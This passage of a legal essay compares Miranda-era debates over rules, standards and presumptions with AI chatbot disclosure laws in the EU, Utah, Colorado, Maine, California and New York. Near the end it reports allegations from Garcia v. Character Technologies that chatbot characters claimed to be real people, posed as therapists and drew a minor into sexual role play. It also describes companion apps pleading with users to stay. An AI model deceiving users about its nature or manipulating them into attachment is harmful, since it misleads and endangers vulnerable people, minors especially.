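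The remaining argument was that a bright-line rule is easy to follow. Blackmun agreed, but thought the rule served mainly "the comfort of corporate managers". Materiality depends on the facts, he wrote, and any approach that makes one fact decisive must cover too much or too little.

He adopted a test that balances the probability of an event against its magnitude. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 and a merger that would add $15 has a one-in-five chance of happening. The prospect is worth about $3 a share, or a tenth of the price, possibly months before anyone agrees on terms. Instead of prescribing this calculation, the Court told judges to look at signs such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and the size of the likely premium. It held that no single event short of closing the deal was necessary or sufficient. Harlan had described the confession cases in almost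 the same terms.

Blackmun rejected the rule Basic favored, which would have helped companies, and also one that would have helped shareholders. The court of appeals had held that otherwise immaterial talks become material once a company denies them. Blackmun considered this rule equally insensitive to what "material" means.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) returned to the subject in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that people could apply inside the nose. Doctors and patients had told the company that some users lost their sense of smell, but in October 2003 it announced that Zicam was "poised for growth". The next month, it warned in an SEC filing that lawsuits over its products might hurt its business, but did not mention that two users had already sued. After a television program reported on the problem in February 2004, the share price fell to $9.94,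 from $13.55 a week earlier.

Matrixx proposed a test that looks more scientific than an agreement in principle. It argued that reports of harm cannot be material unless there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk, meaning one that chance is unlikely to explain. The Court pointed out that doctors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do not wait for statistical significance before they act. If a side effect is rare, researchers may never collect enough data, and a trial to find out whether a drug destroys people's sense of smell may be unethical. The FDA warned Matrixx in 2009 based on 130 reports and other published research, without citing statistically significant data. Reasonable investors might also take such reports seriously.

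The Court did not require companies to disclose every complaint. The FDA entered nearly 500,000 reports of adverse events into its system in 2009 alone. Whether a report matters to investors depends on its source, content and context.

The two decisions settle a narrower question than Harlan's, so they don't vindicate him. The Court defined a word in a ban on misleading investors and found that no single fact could define it. It did not decide whether lawmakers may add a fixed duty alongside the ban. Congress added one in 2006, according to a footnote in *Matrixx*. Makers of over-the-counter drugs must report any serious adverse event to the FDA within 15 business days, whether or not an investor would care.

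The ban also leaves a gap that a fixed duty can fill. Under Rule 10b-5, a company that has no other duty to speak may usually keep quiet about a material fact unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. Matrixx's silence became a problem because the company had talked about growth. A chatbot company under a similar rule could avoid much disclosure by making sure its product never discussed what it was.

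### Deception and the reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception covers more omissions than that. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice, whether a statement or an omission, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances about something material to their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer was misled.

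Two refinements matter for AI. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the very ill, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The 1983 statement also treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, though a company is not responsible for every foolish reading of what it says.

Clark and Harlan liked this sort of standard. The Commission wrote it for advertisements, long before chatbots sold products, but it applies to chatbots without amendment. The Commission can also use it to distinguish a bot that gives out opening hours from one that persuades customers to buy insurance. But the designer of either bot cannot easily tell from the standard, before launch, whether the product needs a label.

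The state laws with reasonable-person triggers narrow the question by fixing in advance what must be disclosed and leaving open only whether a particular product needs the disclosure. Under California's companion law, an operator must disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The operator does not have to work out whether an adult's mistake would affect her decisions. Maine's trigger is similar.

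A standard can also enter the law as an exception to a duty. Colorado's AI Act, according to DLA Piper's January 2026 summary, requires a company to give notice unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. In Maine, a company has a duty only if its bot may mislead. The two rules give the same result when everyone takes the bot for human, or when nobody does. But a company that is unsure can more easily talk itself out of giving notice in Maine than in Colorado, where it needs a reason to stay silent.

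### Article 50 and the obvious machine

The European Union's AI Act takes the same approach as Colorado. Article 50 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to design any system that interacts directly with people so that it discloses that it is AI. They need not do so where this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A separate exception covers some systems used in law enforcement.

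Chatbots and voice assistants have had to identify themselves since August 2, 2026, with no extension. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, deferred only certain parts of Article 50. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* identifies these as the parts on marking and detecting AI-generated content. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty, and a requirement that watermark detection be interoperable follows on February 2, 2027.

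National authorities do most of the enforcing, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. With fines that large, companies wanted to know what "obvious" means. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on July 20, thirteen days before the duty took effect. But its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on November 5, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. For some time after August 2, then, companies had to obey a standard whose official explanation was still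 formally a draft. This can happen when legislators choose a standard, because they leave part of the work of defining the duty until later.

The European Commission (2026) breaks the test into two steps in its guidelines. A provider first identifies the people likely to encounter the system, including those it did not have in mind. It then asks how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is. If the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of the average member. The test is whether that person would find it obvious that she is dealing with AI.

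The Commission reads the exception narrowly. It should apply only where "almost no doubt" remains, and a provider that relies on it must be able to show that its case qualifies. People who know that chatbots exist do not necessarily recognize one when they encounter it. A provider cannot use the exception for a system open to the public if it would be less obvious to vulnerable people that they are dealing with AI.

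The cases that remain mostly involve users who, like White's former police officers, already know what they would be told. The Commission's examples of obvious AI include coding assistants available only to professional developers, in-house assistants for trained employees, and diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. The Commission also lists home appliances that converse only about their own operation, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games if every user would recognize them as such. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify, nor does a help-desk chatbot whose replies users may take for a person's.

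For products aimed at the public, the Commission has turned a standard into something close to a rule. Harlan might have called this the ordinary growth of a flexible test, in which each decided case makes the next one easier. The Commission did this faster than judges would have because it did not have to wait for disputes. But its guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which may later find more things obvious than the Commission does.

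The Commission leaves more room for judgment about how to inform people. A single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Riskier settings, such as AI companions, financial advice or conversations with people in distress, are likely to need reminders. The Commission also warns against showing people so many notices that they stop seeing them, which it calls "banner blindness". It does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions, or a general statement that a website's services use AI, as the only notice.

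Flexibility also helps with technical change. People who could once recognize a synthetic voice within seconds may now mistake it for a person's, and the Commission tells providers to take this growing difficulty into account. What counts as "obvious" can change as the voices improve, without a new vote in the European Parliament. More might someday count as obvious if people come to assume that every help line is a machine.

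### A voice agent that most callers recognize

Suppose a furniture retailer has a voice agent answer its customer line. The agent calls itself Anna, speaks naturally and sometimes pauses as if to think. The retailer surveys 1,000 callers and finds that 700 realized early in the call that Anna was software, while 300 thought they had spoken to an employee. These figures are invented, but reasonable-person tests have to work for products like this one.

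Under the FTC's test, 300 callers in 1,000 are probably a significant minority, and it is hard to call their mistake unreasonable when the retailer chose the name and the pauses. Whether the mistake is material depends on the call. A man who wants to know when his sofa will arrive gets the same date from Anna as he would from an employee. A woman who is arguing about a refund may give up because she thinks a person has listened to her and made a decision. The retailer may therefore owe her a disclosure that it does not owe him, but it cannot tell which kind of call it is until the conversation has started.

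Maine's trigger removes the question of materiality, but a court must still decide whether the bot may mislead a reasonable consumer. The retailer's lawyer would say that the reasonable consumer is one of the 700 callers who were not misled. The state's lawyer would reply that the law requires only that the bot may mislead, and that it has already misled 300. The state's argument seems better, but the survey does not settle the question, and the retailer might win if only 50 callers had been mistaken.

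Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exception does not apply because the public can call the line, some callers will be old or unused to such systems, and the voice sounds human. Anna must say at the start that she is an AI system, and a distinctive tone would not be enough. She must say so again if a caller asks or seems confused about it. The duty falls on the provider, so if the retailer bought Anna from a software company, that company has to build the disclosure in.

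Small changes to the facts show where a standard is useful. If the same agent answers only the retailer's own trained staff, who know that their help line uses AI, the notice is unnecessary and the EU exception applies. If an employee takes the call and reads out answers suggested by an AI system, the caller is not interacting directly with AI, so Article 50 does not require this notice. If the employee transfers the caller to Anna halfway through, a notice at the start of the call would have been inaccurate, because the caller was then speaking to a person. The EU duty runs from the caller's first contact with the AI system, so Anna would give the notice on taking over the call. A legislature could write a separate rule for each of these situations only if it anticipated them.

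Harlan's claim that close cases matter least can also be checked against Anna's case. If she announces herself in two seconds, the 700 callers who already knew lose about 23 minutes in total. If she does not, 300 people go through the call mistaken about whom they are dealing with, and for some of them that may affect a refund. Wrongly staying silent is the more serious mistake, so it makes little sense to spend much effort deciding whether Anna should identify herself. Deciding what else she should disclose takes more thought. A caller who wants a delivery date needs nothing further, but if the retailer also lets Anna sell loans to pay for the furniture, the Commission's guidance on financial advice suggests that one sentence at the start may not be enough.

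## Rebuttable presumptions and other mixed designs

Clark thought the majority had gone too far, but he also wrote that his "dissenting brethren do not go quite far enough". Harlan wanted to keep the old test unchanged, while Clark proposed to shift the burden of proof when the police had left out the warnings.

### Clark's burden of proof

Clark had in mind warnings that the suspect could have a lawyer present and that a court would appoint one if he could not pay. If an officer left them out, the state would have to prove that the suspect had knowingly waived counsel or that the confession was "clearly voluntary."

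This is in effect a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion the law draws unless the other side proves the contrary. A *conclusive presumption* holds regardless of the evidence against it. The common law used both for children accused of crimes. It conclusively presumed that a child under seven could not form a criminal intent, so a prosecutor could not convict a six-year-old, no matter how cunning the child had been. For a child between seven and fourteen, it presumed the same thing but let the prosecutor prove otherwise.

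Warren's rule works like the one for the six-year-old. If the police question a man in custody without warning him, a court treats his answers as compelled when the prosecution offers them to prove guilt, even if evidence shows he talked freely. Rosenthal (2007) points out in *Against Orthodoxy* that even Stephen Schulhofer, perhaps Miranda's most vigorous academic defender, concedes that the decision rests on a "conclusive presumption" of compulsion. Clark would have let the prosecutor rebut that presumption. In White's example of a former police officer who claimed that nobody had warned him, the state could still have won by proving that he knew his rights and chose to talk.

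The burden of proof matters most when nobody can establish what happened, as in Roy Stewart's case, where the record did not show whether he had received any warnings. Clark preferred to dismiss the case because the judgment was not yet final. If the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide it, he thought Stewart should win, because the state had not shown that it gave the warnings and had proved neither a waiver nor a voluntary confession. He would have let prosecutors try to prove these things at a retrial.

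Clark's test looks weaker in Miranda's case. The officers admitted that they had not told Miranda he could have a lawyer present, so Arizona should have had to prove a waiver or a clearly voluntary confession. Clark would have upheld the conviction anyway, along with Vignera's and Westover's, finding in a single sentence "from the circumstances no warrant for reversal". He did not say what evidence met Arizona's burden. He may have agreed with Harlan that the questioning was short and mild. But a presumption so easily rebutted adds little to the old test, and a detective reading Clark's opinion could not have told how much proof would be enough.

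*Miranda and Some Puzzles of 'Prophylactic' Rules* (Caminker, 2001) helps explain why a burden of proof could solve only part of the problem. Caminker separates two kinds of doubt. A judge may not know what happened, often because the officer and the suspect give conflicting accounts. A burden of proof deals with this doubt, since the state loses if it cannot establish the facts. But a judge who knows every fact may still be unsure whether the pressure overbore the suspect's will. Caminker imagines one suspect who is mentally disturbed, very hungry and tired, and is questioned by police for three hours under bright lights. Another is mentally stable, but the police shackle him to a chair for ten hours and tell him he cannot eat again until he confesses. Caminker asks how anyone can know which of them, if either, confessed involuntarily. Requiring the state to prove voluntariness favors the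 suspect, but it does not give the judge a way to measure voluntariness.

Disputes about chatbots involve the same two doubts. A company can produce a log to show that a notice appeared, but even good evidence may not settle whether reasonable people would have recognized the chatbot without one. In the survey of callers who spoke to Anna, the retailer's voice agent, 300 in 1,000 thought they were talking to an employee. That result would probably defeat the retailer if it had the burden of proof, but the retailer would have a better chance if the burden were on the state.

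### The majority's opening for substitutes

The majority opinion also allowed some flexibility. Warren required the warnings unless someone devised "other fully effective means" of telling suspects about their right to silence and giving them a continuous opportunity to use it. He denied that the decision created a "constitutional straitjacket" and encouraged Congress and the states to keep looking for better methods.

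Warren's equivalence clause allows exceptions based on how well a whole procedure works, whereas Clark's test allows them based on the facts of a single case. A detective cannot use the clause to justify leaving out the warnings for a suspect who is a lawyer. But a state could try to replace the warnings for all suspects, for instance by having a magistrate supervise every interrogation.

Warren was inconsistent about how well a substitute for the warnings had to work. In some passages it had to be "fully effective", and in another it had to be "at least as effective" as the warnings. If the warnings protect suspects only partly, a procedure could meet the second test and fail the first.

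Congress responded with section 3501, a 1968 statute that tried to restore the voluntariness test. It listed circumstances for federal judges to consider, such as the delay before the suspect saw a judge and whether he had received advice about silence and counsel, but none of these had to be conclusive. Caminker cites the legal scholar Yale Kamisar's argument that this was an attack on Miranda rather than a good-faith attempt at an alternative. The statute's text supports Kamisar. It protected suspects less than Clark would have, because it made a missing warning one factor among several and did not require the government to prove anything more.

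The Supreme Court did not rule on section 3501 until 2000, when it rejected the statute by seven votes to two. The long wait illustrates a practical defect in the equivalence clause. Nobody had the job of approving a substitute in advance, so a state that wanted to try one would have had to question real suspects under it and risk losing their confessions if a court later disapproved. Reading out four warnings took little effort, and courts were certain to accept it.

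Klein (2001), in *Identifying and (Re)formulating Prophylactic Rules, Safe Harbors, and Incidental Rights*, argued that the Court should invite such experiments more openly by labeling each protective rule it creates, so that legislators know which ones they may try to improve. She thought the 2000 decision had wasted the chance to do this, because the justices stopped calling Miranda prophylactic without explaining what it was instead.

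A legislature can avoid the problem by naming an official who approves substitutes before anyone relies on them. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the state's consumer law, allows the Division of Consumer Protection to make rules about which forms and methods of disclosure do or do not qualify for the chapter's safe harbor. The Division could, for example, accept a particular spoken notice from voice agents that have no screen, so a company would know before launch that the notice qualified.

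### Grano and Strauss

The law professor Joseph Grano thought courts had the power to adopt rebuttable presumptions but not conclusive ones. In a 1985 article on prophylactic rules, he argued from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts authority to decide cases under the law, that a federal court may overturn a state conviction only if the state has broken federal law. A conclusive presumption leads the court to overturn convictions even where the prosecutor could prove that nobody had compelled the suspect to talk. Grano considered this illegitimate because the court is enforcing a requirement it invented. He did not object to rebuttable presumptions, because a state can always overcome one by proving that it did nothing wrong. He could therefore have accepted a test like Clark's, but not Warren's rule.

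David Strauss's 1988 reply, *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules*, argued that both presumptions produce results that a perfectly informed judge would not. Suppose two officers question a suspect gently, give no warnings and keep no record. His confession is voluntary, but the state cannot prove that, so a court applying Clark's test excludes the confession. No one has violated the Constitution in this case either. Judges who assess each confession without any presumption also make mistakes when they believe the wrong witness.

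Strauss therefore proposed to judge both kinds of presumption by the harm from the errors they produce plus the burden of administering them. A conclusive presumption is worth having if hearing argument in every case would be a greater burden than the mistakes it would prevent. Strauss thinks courts already reason this way elsewhere. Caminker describes his example from free speech law, where judges strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content. The judges' underlying concern is whether the legislators meant to suppress an opinion, but they would often get the answer wrong if they tried to decide that directly.

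Strauss is right that a rebuttable presumption does not guarantee correct results, but he counts both kinds of error alike when he adds them up. Grano can still reply that they feel different to the party that suffers them. A prosecutor who loses because she lacks evidence has at least had a hearing, unlike one who has the evidence but may not present it.

The Article III part of Grano's objection has little force against a statute, because legislatures often enact conclusive presumptions. A drinking age of 21, for example, applies to sensible twenty-year-olds as well as reckless ones. For AI disclosure laws, the main remaining question is cost.

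Caminker would assess similar considerations with a test the Supreme Court had used since 1976 to decide how much of a hearing the government owes someone before taking away a benefit. Under that test, a court weighs the person's interest, the number of wrong decisions an extra safeguard would prevent, and the burden on the government. He acknowledged that neither courts nor legislatures can know the true number of wrong decisions. A presumption would be unnecessary if anyone could identify the coerced confessions reliably enough to count them.

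Klein doubted that the argument for prophylactic rules extends to ordinary civil cases under federal statutes. She saw no reason to think that courts consistently favor one side in those cases, and nobody goes to prison if they err. Prison isn't at stake in most chatbot disputes either, but they fit her description less well because the company usually holds the records that would show whether its customers were misled.

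### An example with invented figures

An example with invented numbers illustrates Strauss's sum. There are 1,000 chatbot deployments, and in 200 of them users would be misled without a notice. A missed notice counts as a loss of 20 units, a legal dispute as a loss of 10, and a needless notice, shown to people who already know they are talking to software, as a loss of *c*.

Under a fixed rule, every company gives the notice, so 800 notices are needless. Under a standard, each company decides whether its users would be misled. Fifty companies wrongly stay silent, 80 give a needless notice out of caution, and 50 cases end in a dispute.

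Under a rebuttable presumption, a company must give the notice unless it documents why its users do not need one. This costs 0.5 per deployment. Of the 800 companies with well-informed users, 400 do the paperwork and 400 give the notice because they find it simpler. Ten companies leave out a notice that their users need, and there are 10 disputes.

| Design | Missed notices (20 each) | Needless notices (*c* each) | Disputes (10 each) | Documented exemptions (0.5 each) | Total cost |
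|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800*c* |
| Standard | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 80*c* + 1,500 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 10 | 400 | 10 | 400 | 400*c* + 500 |

The fixed rule is cheapest if *c* is below 1.25, the point at which 800*c* equals 400*c* + 500. The standard is cheapest if *c* is above 3.125, the point at which 400*c* + 500 equals 80*c* + 1,500. Between those values, the presumption is cheapest. At *c* = 2, for example, the rule costs 1,600, the standard 1,660 and the presumption 1,300.

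The fixed rule is best here if a needless notice does less than about 6 percent as much harm as a missed one, and the standard is best if it does more than about 16 percent as much. A two-second announcement at the start of a call about a sofa probably falls well below 6 percent. An hourly interruption in a conversation with a companion chatbot may not, especially if users learn to ignore later notices.

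The presumption's advantage also depends on exemptions being cheap to document. If documenting one cost 1.5 instead of 0.5, the presumption's total would rise to 400*c* + 900, and at every value of *c* either the rule or the standard would cost less. A large retailer can spread the cost of a survey over millions of calls, but a small company may find it easier to show the notice than to prove it unnecessary. For that company, the presumption works much like a fixed rule.

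Companies also may not choose the option with the lowest total burden, because they pay for the paperwork while their users bear most of the annoyance of a needless notice. If 400 companies give needless notices to save themselves half a unit each, their users bear a burden of 400*c*.

Two assumptions behind the figures favor the fixed rule. The first is that every company obeys it and nobody argues about its meaning. The second is that a notice would have corrected the mistake of everyone who needed one. If it would have helped only half of them, the loss from a missed notice would be 10, and the fixed rule would be better only if *c* were below 1.

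### Who has to prove what

Existing AI laws assign the burden of proof differently. New York's companion law requires an operator to notify even a user who plainly knows that the companion is software, so the operator can't avoid the duty by proving that the user knew. Under California's companion law, someone who claims that an operator should have notified an adult user would ordinarily have to show that a reasonable person would have been misled, so the operator wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

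The EU's AI Act comes closest to Clark's test. It has an exception for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, and under the European Commission's guidelines the provider has to show that it qualifies. The Commission reads that exception narrowly, which makes the presumption much harder to rebut than Clark made it in Miranda's case. The law firm Wiley's *AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes a similar exception from Colorado's AI act, then due to take effect in June 2026, but the quoted wording does not settle who has to prove that the AI was obvious.

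In Utah, a seller may stay silent about AI until a customer asks. To show a violation, the Division of Consumer Protection would have to prove that the customer asked clearly and did not get the disclosure. The separate duty for licensed professionals in high-risk interactions applies whether or not anyone asks.

The safe harbor is available in both situations. It protects a person from an enforcement action for failing to make these disclosures if the AI clearly and conspicuously discloses, at the outset of the interaction and throughout it, that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. An opening notice alone is not enough, because the statute says "and" between "outset" and "throughout", although Gluck (2025) has "or" in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection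 law*, legislators added the safe harbor to counterbalance a narrower duty to disclose.

A label that stays on the screen would presumably satisfy the requirement. In a phone call, "throughout" is harder to interpret, and a company might wonder whether the voice agent must repeat the disclosure every minute or only when the subject changes. The Division could settle that by rule.

The safe harbor resembles Clark's proposal in one respect. Police who gave the warnings would have avoided the extra burden of proof, and a Utah company that labels its chatbot avoids arguments about whether a customer's question was clear enough. But Clark would have counted a failure to warn against the police from the start, whereas a Utah seller faces no penalty for silence until someone asks. A company whose customers seldom ask therefore has little reason to seek protection.

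The size of the fine matters here too. Suppose a company's chatbot talks to 10,000 customers a year, 100 of them ask whether it is human, and it answers two of them wrongly. At a maximum of $2,500 per violation, the administrative fines could reach $5,000. A company might accept that risk if it expects to sell much more by letting its chatbot pass for an employee.

Klein's distinction between prophylactic rules and safe harbors comes from constitutional law, but it is useful here. A prophylactic rule may protect a right too much by forbidding some harmless conduct, while a safe harbor may protect it too little by shielding some harmful conduct. For example, a chatbot might always display a small but clear "AI assistant" label, yet answer evasively when a confused customer asks whether she is talking to a person. The company has arguably met the conditions of the safe harbor, even though the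 customer did not get a straight answer.

The protection does not cover other kinds of deception. Under the same chapter, a company cannot defend itself against a claim under the state's consumer protection laws by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. If the labeled chatbot gives a customer deceptive information about the refund policy, the company is still liable. The chapter does not specify who must prove that the safe harbor applies. Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove it, and the company would have the screen designs and chat logs to do so.

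### Utah's mental health chatbots

Utah assigned the burden explicitly in a separate law on mental health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe that it can. Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on a standard, but the duty it imposes is a fixed rule. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user first gets access, at the start of an interaction if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks.

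The law also gives suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law. To use it, a supplier must show that it wrote a policy, filed it with the state, put it into practice, and complied with all of it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep documents on, for example, the training data and the underlying models. Suppliers write these policies themselves, as frontier developers do their safety frameworks, but Utah lists fifteen procedures a policy must describe. One is testing to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

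The bill's introductory summary calls this protection "rebuttable presumptions" for suppliers who comply, but the operative section creates an *affirmative defense*, which the accused supplier has to prove. The difference could decide a case. If the law presumed that a supplier with a policy had acted properly, the state would have to prove otherwise. Under the enacted wording, a supplier that cannot produce its documentation on training data loses the defense, even if its chatbot has harmed nobody.

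The defense does not excuse a missing notice, and the state can fine the supplier up to $2,500 per violation regardless of what the user already knew. A supplier that leaves out the notice could also lose its defense to the licensing charge, because its filed policy must describe how it ensures compliance with the notice rule.

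## The case for regulating conduct instead of relying on warnings

William Stuntz, a law professor at Harvard, thought Miranda required too little of the police, not too much as the dissenters of 1966 had feared. His *Miranda's Mistake* (2001) argues that the warnings do almost nothing to restrain harsh questioning and may hinder rules that would. A legislator who agreed with him would worry less about what a chatbot must disclose than about how it behaves afterwards.

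### A choice that comes too early

Under the voluntariness test, judges had to decide which police tactics went too far. Stuntz starts by observing that Miranda gave this job to suspects. A suspect who dislikes how the police treat him can refuse to talk or ask for a lawyer, and the police must then stop questioning him. If suspects reliably ended abusive interrogations and let fair ones continue, judges would seldom need to evaluate the tactics themselves.

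Stuntz thought suspects could not do this because they choose too early. Officers give the warnings before any questioning, when the suspect cannot know whether the detective will chat with him for half an hour or lie to him all night. The suspect's decision therefore depends on what he knew when he entered the room. A man who has been arrested several times may have learned that talking rarely helps, while someone in custody for the first time often wants to explain himself.

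Suppose that 20 of 100 suspects know enough to refuse questioning and 80 do not. By chance, half of each group gets a fair detective and half gets an abusive one. Ten suspects refuse to talk to each detective, and each detective questions the other 40. The warnings have prevented as many fair interrogations as abusive ones, and they have not helped the 40 people the abusive detective still questions.

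Miranda lets a suspect stop the questioning once he has seen what it is like, but Stuntz thought this seldom happened. Pressure that gets people to talk also discourages them from stopping. In his view, experienced suspects could avoid even mild questions while everyone else got little protection from severe ones. Warren had hoped for the opposite, a rule that did not favor sophisticated suspects.

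Stuntz also concluded that a judge who finds that the officers gave the warnings and the suspect waived his rights can easily dispose of the case and has less reason to examine what happened next. He added that courts and legislatures feel less need to look for a better way to prevent abusive interrogation while they regard Miranda as the solution.

### What a waiver does to later review

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004) gave Stuntz some support. Patrice Seibert had been present when two of her sons and their friends planned to burn down the family's mobile home to hide how another son had died. Donald Rector, a mentally ill teenager who lived with them, died in the fire. Police woke Seibert at 3 a.m. in the hospital where one of her sons was being treated for burns and took her to the station.

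Officer Richard Hanrahan had told the arresting officer not to warn her. Hanrahan questioned her for 30 to 40 minutes, squeezing her arm and repeating that Donald was also to die in his sleep. When she admitted knowing this, he gave her a 20-minute break. Then he turned on a tape recorder, read her the Miranda warnings, got a signed waiver and had her repeat the admissions. He testified that he had deliberately withheld the warnings, a method he had learned in training.

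The justices excluded the second confession by five votes to four. Justice David Souter, writing for four of them, thought that warnings given at that point were unlikely to work, because a woman who had just confessed would hardly believe she could still remain silent. She might also take the warning that anything she said could be used against her to mean that her first confession already counted. Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote on a narrower ground. He would exclude the later statement when officers used the two-step method on purpose, unless they had first cured the problem, for example by taking a long break or explaining that the first statement probably could not be used.

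Souter also wrote that when officers warn a suspect on time and get a waiver, this has generally produced "a virtual ticket of admissibility". A defendant needs "unusual stamina" to keep arguing that his confession was involuntary, and the litigation tends to end with a finding that the waiver was valid. Stuntz had made a similar point about judges.

The question the Court left undecided also supports him. Souter wrote in a footnote that there was no need to assess whether Seibert had spoken voluntarily, because the warnings were inadequate. Police officers could therefore learn from the decision that they must not save the warnings for the middle of an interrogation, but not whether they may squeeze a suspect's arm.

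Souter himself gave a more favorable explanation for why challenges rarely succeed, though. He thought that officers customarily give the warnings in circumstances that leave a suspect a real choice, in which case few of the resulting confessions would be involuntary. The police may also have given up cruder methods since the 1930s. A count of failed challenges therefore cannot show whether judges are lax or the police are behaving well. Seibert also won her case, and Souter called it "absurd" to think that merely reciting the warnings is always enough.

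In *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010), the Supreme Court made it easier for prosecutors to use what a suspect says after being warned. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the main opinions. Michigan detectives who suspected Van Chester Thompkins of murder gave him a form listing five warnings. Thompkins read one aloud and refused to sign. He said very little for the next two hours and 45 minutes. Then a detective asked whether he prayed to God to forgive him "for shooting that boy down", and he answered yes. The jury heard this answer, and Thompkins received a life sentence.

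His lawyers argued that by staying silent for so long, he had claimed his right to silence. Kennedy, writing for five justices, replied that a suspect must claim the right unambiguously, so that officers do not have to guess. He also held that if Thompkins had received and understood the warnings, an uncoerced answer was enough by itself to establish that he had waived the right. Warren, by contrast, had treated lengthy questioning before a confession as strong evidence against a waiver.

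Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with three colleagues, called this a "dilution of the prosecution's burden of proof". She also found it odd that a suspect must now speak to keep his right to silence. Charles Weisselberg, a law professor at Berkeley, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court backs off strict enforcement of Miranda rights* (2010) that the decision approved of officers giving the warnings and then questioning a suspect without first asking whether he wants to waive his rights.

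One of Kennedy's arguments made the problem Stuntz complained about part of legal doctrine. He took Miranda to hold that a full understanding of the rights is "sufficient to dispel whatever coercion is inherent in the interrogation process". A judge who believes this has little reason to ask how three hours of questioning affected a suspect who understood his rights. Kennedy did consider this briefly, noting that nobody had threatened or injured Thompkins, that the room was of ordinary size, and that he knew of no authority for treating an interrogation of that length as inherently coercive.

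He added that the police need not repeat the warnings. New York's companion chatbot law requires a notice every three hours, but even on that schedule, Thompkins would have answered the question about prayer about 15 minutes before the second notice.

### Voluntariness and recording as a reply

Defenders of Miranda can answer that judges may still examine tactics under the voluntariness test, even when the police gave the warnings perfectly. States can also require the police to record interrogations, which gives judges the evidence they lacked in 1966. While Miranda was in force, Alaska's supreme court required recording in 1985, Minnesota's did so in 1994, and the Illinois legislature required it for homicide cases in 2003.

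These examples suggest that a weak rule does not always block a better one. But a recording only shows what the officers did, and a judge still has to decide whether it was allowed. An officer can also choose when to start recording, as Hanrahan did by recording only the part of the interrogation that followed the warnings.

Stuntz's argument that Miranda blocked other limits on police questioning fits the courts well but Congress less well. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on whether confessions were voluntary about once a year before Miranda and has done so only a handful of times since, so officers have had little new guidance on tactics. When Congress tried to undo Miranda in 1968, it set no limits on deception or on the length of questioning. Suspects had few supporters in Congress, and they would probably have had few even without Miranda.

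### A notice before the conversation

Stuntz's point about timing also applies to chatbots. A woman who keeps chatting after reading that she is not communicating with a human has shown that she is willing to talk to software. She has not agreed to flattery, or to messages that plead with her to stay, because she has not seen any yet. The notice also gives her no reason to prefer a companion app that suggests a break after an hour over one that answers every "goodnight" with a message urging the user to stay, because both may open with the same notice.

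Unlike a suspect, she can use the second app for a week, find it unpleasant and delete it. Many adults probably need no more protection than that. But an app designed to create attachment works best on people who do not find it unpleasant, and they become less likely to leave as they grow more attached.

### What a disclaimer could settle in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and left his basketball team. In February 2024, he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

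Character.AI already showed users a kind of disclaimer. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in October 2024 that a line above every chat reminded them that everything the characters said was made up. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not mention this line in her 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a lawsuit, and she let most of the claims proceed. Her order is still useful because it separates claims a disclaimer might answer from claims it could not.

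A disclaimer matters most to the claim of deception. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked, and that others posed as licensed therapists. She also alleged that her son Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that the character he loved was not real. Roose wrote that Sewell knew he was talking to software. If Roose was right, the claim of deception is weaker, but a notice would also have done little good, because Sewell had no false belief for it to correct.

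In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. A line saying that the characters make things up does not tell a parent that one of them may engage a child in sexual role play. The defendants objected that Garcia had not said that she usually read warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required her to say so, but noted that a plaintiff who fails to read a label cannot win on this ground, because the missing warning would not have changed what she did. A company may therefore defeat this kind of claim by putting a proper warning on its product, even if nobody reads it.

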